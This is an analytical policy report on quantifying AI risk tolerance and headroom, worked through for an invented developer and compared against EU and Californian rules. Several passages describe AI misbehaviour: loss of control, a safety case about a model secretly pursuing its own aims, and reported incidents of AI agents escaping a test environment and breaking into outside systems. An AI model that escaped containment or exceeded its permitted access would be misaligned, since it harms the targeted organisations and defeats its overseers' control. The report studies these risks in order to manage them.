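*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in July 2026, gives a cyber estimate that is closer to the form a tolerance needs. It concerns malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, as NotPetya did in 2017. GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare exploits such a worm needs. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

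The largest surveys cover all harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

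In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Spreading the first row's probabilities evenly over the four and a half years from the survey, in May and June 2026, to the end of 2030 gives about 1 in 5,600 a year with slow progress and 1 in 450 with rapid progress. Both exceed a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, even though the harm is far worse than the catastrophes in most developers' frameworks.

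The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller harm by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

A developer can't estimate its own risk from these forecasts alone, because they cover every company's AI and don't describe how the harm would happen. The developer would also need to know how much its own models contribute to the total and how its safeguards change that contribution.

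Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people can't stop it, appears to have no published model comparable to those for cyber attacks. SaferAI says its approach to this risk is much more qualitative. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject for research. A model of loss of control would have no history to draw on like the known criminal groups, past attacks and recorded losses used in cyber models. A developer that reports headroom for all catastrophes would therefore have to estimate this risk by judgement, which could easily affect the total more than the risks it had modelled carefully.

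### Weak points in the evidence

Even the figures for ordinary cybercrime are uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (2026) compared 27 existing estimates and built a new one partly by scaling up a British survey of businesses worldwide. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet, so the success rates in SaferAI's models are based on limited data. There are no data on the worst attacks. According to another July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, a catastrophic cyber attack on the American power grid would have to cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded.

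Benchmarks are also imperfect substitutes for real attacks. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). Yet phishing, which depends on social engineering, had the largest increase in SaferAI's results. The estimators had to use a model's hacking skills to guess how well it would deceive people. SaferAI now thinks relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation, and plans to add more realistic tests and incident reports.

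A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing a new AI model to experts and asking them how large the total risk is. Experts can consider that attackers would multiply if a method proved profitable and that defenders would spend more as losses grew, whereas SaferAI's risk models hold defences constant. The commenter added that if experts agree on each step but disagree about the total, the structure of the risk model obscures their disagreement.

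SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. Older research on elicitation also favours dividing a question into parts, though SaferAI acknowledged that this may not apply to its models. SaferAI would like to try both methods and use the direct forecasts to correct the detailed ones. Doing both seems best for a headroom report, because outsiders can see from the detailed model which assumption to dispute, and a large gap between the two totals would suggest that something is missing.

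SaferAI also treats the factors as independent when it combines them. Suppose each of the four factors in a cyber model is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about four, but it is wrong by a factor of 16 if they all go in the same direction. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents, which would be the best way to find errors that compound like this.

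Safeguards raise a similar problem. The cyber models leave them out and assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, because determined people could still jailbreak the leading AI models in 2025. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. A developer with several safeguards would then have to allow for the chance that several fail from the same cause, as with the reactor valves.

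Suppose that without safeguards AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, as in the first survey, and that a developer has two safeguards that each fail against 10% of attackers. If the failures are independent, 1% of attackers get past both, and the added risk is 0.012%. But an attacker who can beat one safeguard is probably better than average at beating the other. If half of those who get past the first also get past the second, 5% of attackers get past both, and the added risk is 0.06%. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the developer would be slightly over it in the first case and at six times the tolerance in the second, although separate tests of each safeguard would give the same results in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to test the safeguards together against the same attackers.

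## A headroom report worked through for an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, has a full set of risk estimates but still has to compare a wide range with a single limit. Its board will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that the company's systems cause an incident that kills at least 1,000 people. The tolerance applies to absolute risk from the whole company, including training, internal use, public release and theft of its models.

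The numbers have to be invented because developers don't publish theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that one developer state whatever risk tolerance it currently uses, since it must already be using one.

Larkfield's analysts put the median risk at 1 in 100,000 a year. They treat their uncertainty as lognormal, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which gives a 90% interval from 1 in 4.4 million to 1 in 2,300. The top of that interval is nearly 2,000 times the bottom. The published biological estimates have narrower ranges, but Larkfield's estimate has to cover every route to the harm, including loss of control, for which it has no comparable model.

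### One estimate, three amounts of headroom

By the median, Larkfield has a headroom ratio of 0.0001/0.00001 = 10.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Here s is one order of magnitude, which is ln 10, or about 2.303, so the mean is e^(2.303²/2), or about 14, times the median. The mean risk is therefore about 1.4 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

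In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The 95th percentile of Larkfield's estimate is therefore 4.4 in 10,000, which is 10^1.645, or about 44, times the median.

| Summary | Annual risk | Headroom ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 1.4 in 10,000 | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| 95th percentile | 4.4 in 10,000 | 0.23 | −0.64 |

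The limit is exactly one standard deviation above the median, so there is about a 16% chance that the true risk exceeds it.

The mean is so far above the median because there is a small chance that the risk is very high. The analysts think there is about a 1% chance that the annual risk is above 1 in 500, and this 1% contributes half of the mean. Larkfield's headroom, when calculated from the mean, therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution its analysts know least about. The next table keeps the median at 1 in 100,000 and changes only the standard deviation.

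| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Headroom ratio by the mean | Headroom ratio by the 95th percentile | Chance of being over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 16% |

If the analysts lowered their standard deviation from 1 to 0.9, the mean would fall to 0.86 in 10,000 and Larkfield would be within its limit. An insurer can gain headroom in the same way by revising the volatility it assumes for its coverage.

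### Which summary to name in advance

The median fairly summarizes the analysts' central view, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed using it when revising the radiation standards for Yucca Mountain, a planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada. For the period from 10,000 to 1 million years after closure, the EPA would have compared the median projected dose with the limit, because a few very high results could dominate the mean. In the final rule, the EPA (2008) adopted the mean for the whole period instead.

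The median is hard to defend for a limit on mass deaths, because it would still be 1 in 100,000 if the worst 1% of Larkfield's distribution represented an annual risk of 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 500. It is more useful for tracking changes from one report to the next, since small revisions to the tail don't move it.

The mean is the probability Larkfield should use when betting on whether a catastrophe will happen next year. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. Its probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, although the median of its risk estimate is zero. Means can also be added, so Larkfield can sum the mean risks from cyber attacks, biological attacks and loss of control, and a regulator can sum the means of several developers. These sums are slightly too high if two catastrophes could happen in the same year. The NRC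 also uses the mean for reactors.

A limit on the 95th percentile suits a regulator that wants the developer to bear the burden of proof. It means that the chance of the risk being over the limit must be at most 5%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes certifying AI systems by an upper bound on their failure rate, acknowledges two drawbacks. A conservative bound may lead a developer to abandon a system that is safe enough, and there is always some chance that the true rate is above the bound. The percentile also doesn't reflect how far above it the risk might be.

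Percentiles don't add up the way means do. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several 95% bounds gives a total more pessimistic than a 95% bound. With tails as long as Larkfield's, the sum can instead be slightly too low. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, found that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and they recommend being candid rather than conservative.

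*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* lets a developer compare either the mean or the upper end of the interval with its threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends further work with a larger sample. That is good advice for a trial of how much a model helps novices, but Larkfield is estimating the risk of catastrophes and can't collect a larger sample of them, so it has to decide on the existing evidence. Unless its board has already chosen which figure to compare, Larkfield can truthfully report either tenfold headroom or none.

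The mean seems the best default because the public is exposed to the whole distribution, including the tail. Publishing the 95th percentile beside it would show how much the result depends on the uncertainty. With the standard deviation unchanged, Larkfield would need a median of about 1 in 142,000 for the mean to meet its limit, and about 1 in 441,000 for the 95th percentile to meet it.

### If the safety argument is wrong

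Larkfield's distribution describes the uncertainty its analysts have thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

They give the example of a report that puts a risk at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

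Suppose there is a 1% chance that Larkfield's safety argument has a serious flaw, and that the annual risk is 2% if it does. This possibility adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the tolerance. Adding the mean risk for the case where the argument is sound gives a total of about 3.4 in 10,000 and a headroom ratio of 0.3.

Larkfield couldn't fix this by improving its calculated estimate. Even if its analysts calculated a risk of zero, the total would still be 2 in 10,000, so the headroom ratio could not exceed 0.5. In general, the ratio can't exceed the tolerance divided by the risk that a flawed argument adds.

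| Chance the argument is flawed | Annual risk if it is | Added risk | Highest credible headroom ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 10 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01 in 10,000 | 100 |

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on an analysis that put the risk of destroying the Earth in one particular way below 2 in a billion a year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance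 of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed an actual flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The corrected risk was even lower, but the original authors couldn't have known that.

Safety arguments for AI have had less scrutiny. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The case assumed that such harm would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that this premise was not established. In July 2024, one faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers with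 no stealth involved. If a premise like this is wrong, better test results won't make the conclusion sound.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven independent parts. They calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every part, which they expected to be very hard to achieve. Even then, the 5% chance of a flaw would put Larkfield in the top row of the table. To reduce that chance to 1%, Larkfield would need about 99.86% confidence in every part.

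One reasonable objection to the adjustment is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when a calculated risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This reply is somewhat weaker for Larkfield, whose estimate is less extreme than theirs, but the true risk could still be much further above the estimate than below it.

The other objection is that the adjustment might count the same doubt twice, because the analysts may have already widened their distribution to allow for flaws. Larkfield's distribution gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the annual risk is above 2%, so it leaves out most of the 1% chance in the example. The analysts should still say which doubts they included.

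The 1% and the 2% are also guesses, and a developer could choose lower ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. Larkfield should therefore publish this adjustment on its own line, where readers can substitute their own figures. A regulator could also limit what developers may claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a British guideline under which nuclear operators could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence.

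A second, independent argument would help more than refining the first. For example, physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't create a dangerous black hole. Any black hole should evaporate. One that didn't evaporate should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like it without destroying the Earth. If a black hole neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or others like it would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If Larkfield had a second argument with an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.1%, and the added risk would fall to 0.2 in 10,000. But if the second argument shared half of the first one's flaws, the added risk would be at least 1 in 10,000, which is the whole tolerance.

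### What a clean record can show

Larkfield cannot realistically prove its headroom by operating for years without a catastrophe. If the annual risk is p, the chance of n clean years in a row, meaning years without a catastrophe, is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the annual risk of about 3/n. Larkfield would therefore need about 30,000 clean years to show that its annual risk was below 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 to show tenfold headroom. Eight similar developers that pooled their records would still need about 3,750 years each to show that the typical risk was within the limit.

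The same arithmetic applies to software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program's failure rate is below 1 in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a failure. Aviation has a similar target for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that engineers use it as a target for the safety argument and don't claim to have measured a rate that low. AI developers are in a worse position than aircraft makers because they lack data on failure rates, their systems keep changing, and they can't list all the ways a system might fail.

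Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian method, in which an observer updates a starting belief on the evidence. An observer who begins with no view about a system, and sees it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. After five years without a catastrophe, that observer would put the chance of one in the sixth year at 1 in 6. This is not an estimate of Larkfield's risk, but it suggests that nearly all of the company's confidence has to come from its risk model rather than its record.

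A clean record also changes Larkfield's own estimate very little. Ten years without a catastrophe would make very high values less likely, which would lower the mean by about 10% but leave the median almost unchanged. A single clean quarter would lower the mean by less than 1%.

The years must also be comparable, but Larkfield's models in 2030 will have different abilities from its models in 2026, and more people may be trying to misuse them. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are, so engineers couldn't say how much an old product's record should count for a new one. A developer that replaces its models every few months has the same difficulty with each replacement.

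Tests are much more informative about the parts of the estimate. By the calculation in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), 299 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%. Larkfield could run that many attacks on a safeguard in a week. The results would hold only for attacks like the ones it tried, and Larkfield would still need the risk model to connect the failure rate to deaths.

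If a safeguard fails a test and Larkfield repairs it, the company can't assume the new version is better, because a repair can introduce a new fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that discarding the old results and restarting the count isn't necessarily the cautious choice. Repairs also bring smaller and smaller improvements, since testers tend to find the most common faults first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average.

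Larkfield could also check its risk model against smaller harms. If the model predicts about four incidents a year with $10 million in damage, and twelve happen, something is wrong with it. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of test for risk estimates that also predict smaller and more common disasters. The test works less well for loss of control, which may not produce a series of smaller incidents first.

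### The one-page report

Larkfield's board has chosen to compare the mean with its tolerance. It also requires a headroom ratio of 2 as a safety margin, which AI companies often leave out, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Because the mean already reflects the analysts' uncertainty, the margin only has to allow for growth in the risk before the next report. The company's quarterly report might look like this.

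| Item | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | One incident that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without Larkfield's systems |
| Scope | Absolute risk from training, internal use, release and theft of all models |
| Tolerance | 1 in 10,000 a year, compared with the mean; unchanged since the last report |
| Estimate after safeguards | Median 1 in 100,000; mean 1 in 7,100 |
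| 90% interval | 1 in 4.4 million to 1 in 2,300 |
| Headroom ratio | 10 by the median; 0.7 by the mean; 0.23 by the 95th percentile |
| Chance of being over the tolerance | 16% |
| Allowance for a flawed argument | 1% × 2% = 2 in 10,000; headroom by the mean falls to 0.3 |
| Safety margin | Ratio of 2 by the mean; not met |
| Change in the median | From 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000: new evidence × 1.25, new method × 0.4 |
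| Valid until | The next report in three months, or any new model or weaker safeguard |
| Action | No new releases; restrict the riskiest uses; commission an independent safety argument |

The entry for the change in the median separates the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new method, so that readers don't mistake a change of method for an improvement in safety. Larkfield first applies the old method to the new evidence, and the estimated risk rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 40,000 because its latest model is more capable. It then switches to the new method, and the estimate falls to 1 in 100,000. The median headroom has doubled from 5 to 10, but under the old method it would have fallen to 4.

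The new method may still be better, and if Larkfield has corrected a mistake, it should use the lower figure. But if it has replaced human experts with simulated ones, readers should be suspicious, because SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes gave much lower figures. Larkfield should always apply the evidence first, because reversing the steps can change the split. A change in the standard deviation needs the same treatment, because it can move the mean without moving the median.

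The expiry date matters because Larkfield is trying to make its models more capable, which can invalidate its safety argument. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommended that such a case specify how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-month validity period in a safety case for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. The company has to revalidate the case before a new version of the model can add code to its products. Srivastava suggests giving each piece of evidence its own expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether that method improves decisions.

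Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also set a target of 1 in 10,000 for their fictional company. They hadn't derived the number or assessed their confidence in meeting it, and they list this as an open problem. Larkfield's board would need to attach its reasons for choosing the same target, since they won't fit on one page.

Larkfield is over its limit even without the allowance for a flawed argument, so the action doesn't depend on that allowance. Cutting its risk by about 30% would bring the calculated mean down to the limit, and cutting it by about 65% would restore the safety margin. Meeting the limit with the allowance included is harder. Larkfield could, for example, reduce the mean and the allowance to 0.5 in 10,000 each. That would require cutting the allowance by three-quarters, so the board has asked for an independent argument as well as stronger safeguards. Restricting the riskiest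 uses could help reduce both the mean and the allowance, if it limits the damage a model could do when the analysts are wrong about it.

### Telling a change from noise

Larkfield's median has halved since the last report, a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Each estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, but the trend can be more reliable than either estimate if the company uses the same model and the same experts each time. Both reports then contain many of the same errors, which cancel when the company compares them.

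The more correlated the errors in the two reports are, the more they cancel. If the correlation is c, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2(1 − c)) orders of magnitude. The table shows how large a change must be to fall outside the range that errors alone would produce 95% of the time.

| Correlation between the errors | Smallest change that stands out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 590-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.5-fold |
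| 0.99 | 1.9-fold |

A halving would stand out only if the correlation were about 0.99, which is unlikely when Larkfield has just changed its method. The 25% increase from new evidence wouldn't stand out in any of these cases. Larkfield therefore can't tell from the two estimates alone whether its risk rose or fell.

Larkfield could measure part of the noise by asking a second team to repeat the estimate from the same evidence without seeing the first result. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that outsiders may be unable to reproduce subjective probabilities. They suggest having language models simulate the experts in a structured series of estimates, which would make the process easier to repeat. Simulated experts would reduce the noise between reports, but they could make the same mistake every time.

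Even a small amount of noise delays the detection of a real trend. Suppose repeated estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude and the true risk doubles every six months. Larkfield would need to compare two reports about a year apart to distinguish the increase from noise. By then its risk would have quadrupled, and a safety margin of 2 would have been used up after the first six months. Larkfield should therefore act when its estimate crosses the margin, without waiting for proof that the change is real.

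It can detect changes in the inputs much sooner. With 1,000 test attacks a quarter, for example, it could tell that a safeguard's failure rate had risen from 1% to 3%. That increase would triple the estimated risk for any route to harm in which an attacker has to get past that safeguard.

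## European and American rules on acceptable AI risk

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send a regulator much of what is in the fictional Larkfield's one-page report. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that follow the code get a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume they are complying with the Act.

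The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The drafters still expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Those companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

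### How close the code comes to headroom

Measure 3.4 requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The developer includes these estimates in a Model Report, which it must give to the European Commission's AI Office, the enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models.

Measure 4.1 is the closest the code comes to a risk tolerance. The developer sets acceptance criteria for each risk, explains how it will use them, and justifies why it believes they keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It must apply the criteria with a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests missing some of its abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer that took this history seriously might want a large margin, because early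 risk estimates for reactors and some rockets were too low by a factor of up to about ten.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must do the same if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This condition comes very close to requiring the developer to measure headroom, because a developer can't tell how soon it will reach a limit unless it knows how far away the limit is and how fast the risk is growing.

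Measure 7.2 requires the developer's Model Report to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a changelog that explains what changed and why.

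The AI Office therefore receives a risk estimate, acceptance criteria, a safety margin and something like an expiry date. If the estimate and the criteria were probabilities of the same harm over the same period, the Office could calculate headroom by dividing one by the other.

### Where it stops short

Measure 3.4 accepts non-numerical estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A developer could report a moderate risk, declare that it accepts moderate risks, and describe its margin in words. Nobody could tell whether the risk was just under the limit or a thousand times below it.

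A matrix with numbers can also be too coarse to measure headroom. The code's example of a quantitative format pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. If a developer puts a risk in the cell for a 1–5% chance of €1–5 billion in damage, the expected damage could be anywhere from €10 million to €250 million. Within that 25-fold range, the risk could grow fivefold, eliminating a headroom ratio of 5, without leaving its cell.

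Developers also choose their own criteria, whereas a regulator sets the safety goals for American reactors. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote SaferAI's proposal, argues that future rules should set explicit limits on risk, as aviation regulators do. He accepts that regulators would struggle to do this for every risk while the methods are so immature.

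The code's scope is also narrower than Larkfield's. A developer assesses whether each model's risks are acceptable, so one with five models could pass five times without adding up the total risk. Papadatos points out that the code excludes models a company uses only internally, because the Act covers only models on the EU market. He considers this a crucial gap for loss-of-control risk. Some duties also depend on what other companies have released, which is marginal-risk reasoning. A developer doesn't have to follow the code's security commitment for a model less capable than one anybody can download, so a rival's release can remove that duty.

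The public sees little of what developers report under the code. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, which must respect commercial confidentiality. CSET notes that they have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code doesn't require them to publish any equivalent of an insurer's coverage ratio, which insurers publish while keeping their full risk assessments private.

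### Distance to a capability tier

Developers who follow Measure 4.1 must define tiers for each of the four specified risks. They must base these tiers on what a model can do, although they may add risk estimates. The distance to the next tier is not the same as headroom, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a developer sets a tier at 70% on a test of biological knowledge and has a risk tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The figures in the table are invented.

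| Situation | Test score | Distance to tier | Annual risk | Headroom ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 20 points | 1 in 50,000 | 5 |
| Criminals find a reliable jailbreak | 50% | 20 points | 1 in 8,000 | 0.8 |
| New model, same safeguards | 72% | −2 points | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 |
| New model, much stronger safeguards | 72% | −2 points | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The jailbreak puts the developer over its risk limit without changing its distance to the tier. In the last row, the model is past the tier, but the developer has more headroom than it started with. Reaching a tier is a signal to add safeguards, while reaching a risk limit means existing safeguards are no longer enough. The risk added by each point also varies, since going from 50% to 60% might add very little risk and going from 60% to 70% a great deal.

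The code also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a higher one, and can then report a positive distance to that new tier. Headroom to a fixed risk limit doesn't reset when a developer adds a tier.

One advantage of tiers is that a developer can measure its distance to them directly. For each risk with tiers, the code also requires the developer to estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. This gives the AI Office some of the early warning that a trend in headroom would provide, though the warning is about capability rather than risk.

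### Whether fixed criteria stay fixed

Having developers set their criteria in advance is better than letting each one decide at release. But CSET overstates the effect when it claims that developers therefore "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". The criteria are in the developer's own framework, which Measure 1.3 lets the developer update "as appropriate".

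An updated framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The developer must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The code also requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but doesn't clearly say whether this deadline applies to updates. If it does, the AI Office would have at least a week with the new version before the release. If it doesn't, a company could confirm a looser tier on a Monday, release a model that depends on it on Wednesday, and send the AI Office the new framework the next Monday.

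Unlike the British rules on insurers' risk appetite, the code doesn't rule out changes made solely to justify a particular action. It also lets each developer decide how to confirm an updated framework.

The code does make it harder to loosen criteria quietly. In the Model Report, normally due by the day of release, a company must justify why the risks are acceptable, so the AI Office would see any argument that relied on the new tier. The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art", and the code's examples of reasons for an early review are all problems, such as a serious incident or a weakened safeguard. A regulator could use these provisions to challenge a change made for convenience. Even so, xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, after it had signed the safety chapter.

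If a risk estimate comes out too high, a developer may be able to meet its criteria without changing them. It can reconsider whether the risk is "high" or only "moderate", or decide that a smaller safety margin is appropriate. Fixing the criteria in advance doesn't prevent this, because the estimate and the size of the margin are also matters of judgement.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but has to show this another way. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller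 fines.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict their availability, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million. Papadatos nevertheless doubted that the fines would deter companies that were already spending far more than they earned.

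The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents AI providers reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

The first serious test of the EU rules concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) explains in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had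 been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safeguards. None of the reported questions concerns the level of risk either company accepts or the size of its safety margin.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), but Bloomberg's sources expected investigations to begin in December or January.

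Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If testing is exempt, a developer could report ample headroom to a tolerance based on the Act while leaving out the activity that led to both break-ins.

The AI Office also has limited means of checking what developers report. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and their allies warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including safety test results.

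### Fifty casualties and $1 billion

California's SB 53 is more specific than the EU code about severity. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model, so the definition covers a model that never leaves the company, which the EU code may not.

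SB 53 specifies the severity, the activities and the part the model must play in the harm, but not a probability or a period. "Foreseeable" and "material" both relate to likelihood, but neither is defined by a number. An annual chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100,000 a year, which hardly seems material for a company with billions in revenue. The same chance of killing 50 people might seem material to almost anyone. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, used a narrower test, also without a number. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

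The definition also differs in purpose from a tolerance, because it establishes which risks developers must assess and manage, while developers decide how much of those risks to accept. Two developers could estimate annual risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for the same harm, and both could comply if they followed their own frameworks.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies a role in verifying what they say. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy at a time when fixed rules could quickly become outdated. California also makes more of this information public than the EU does. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, as ZwillGen (2025) notes, update them every year. If a developer put a tolerance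 in its framework, anyone could check whether the number had changed.

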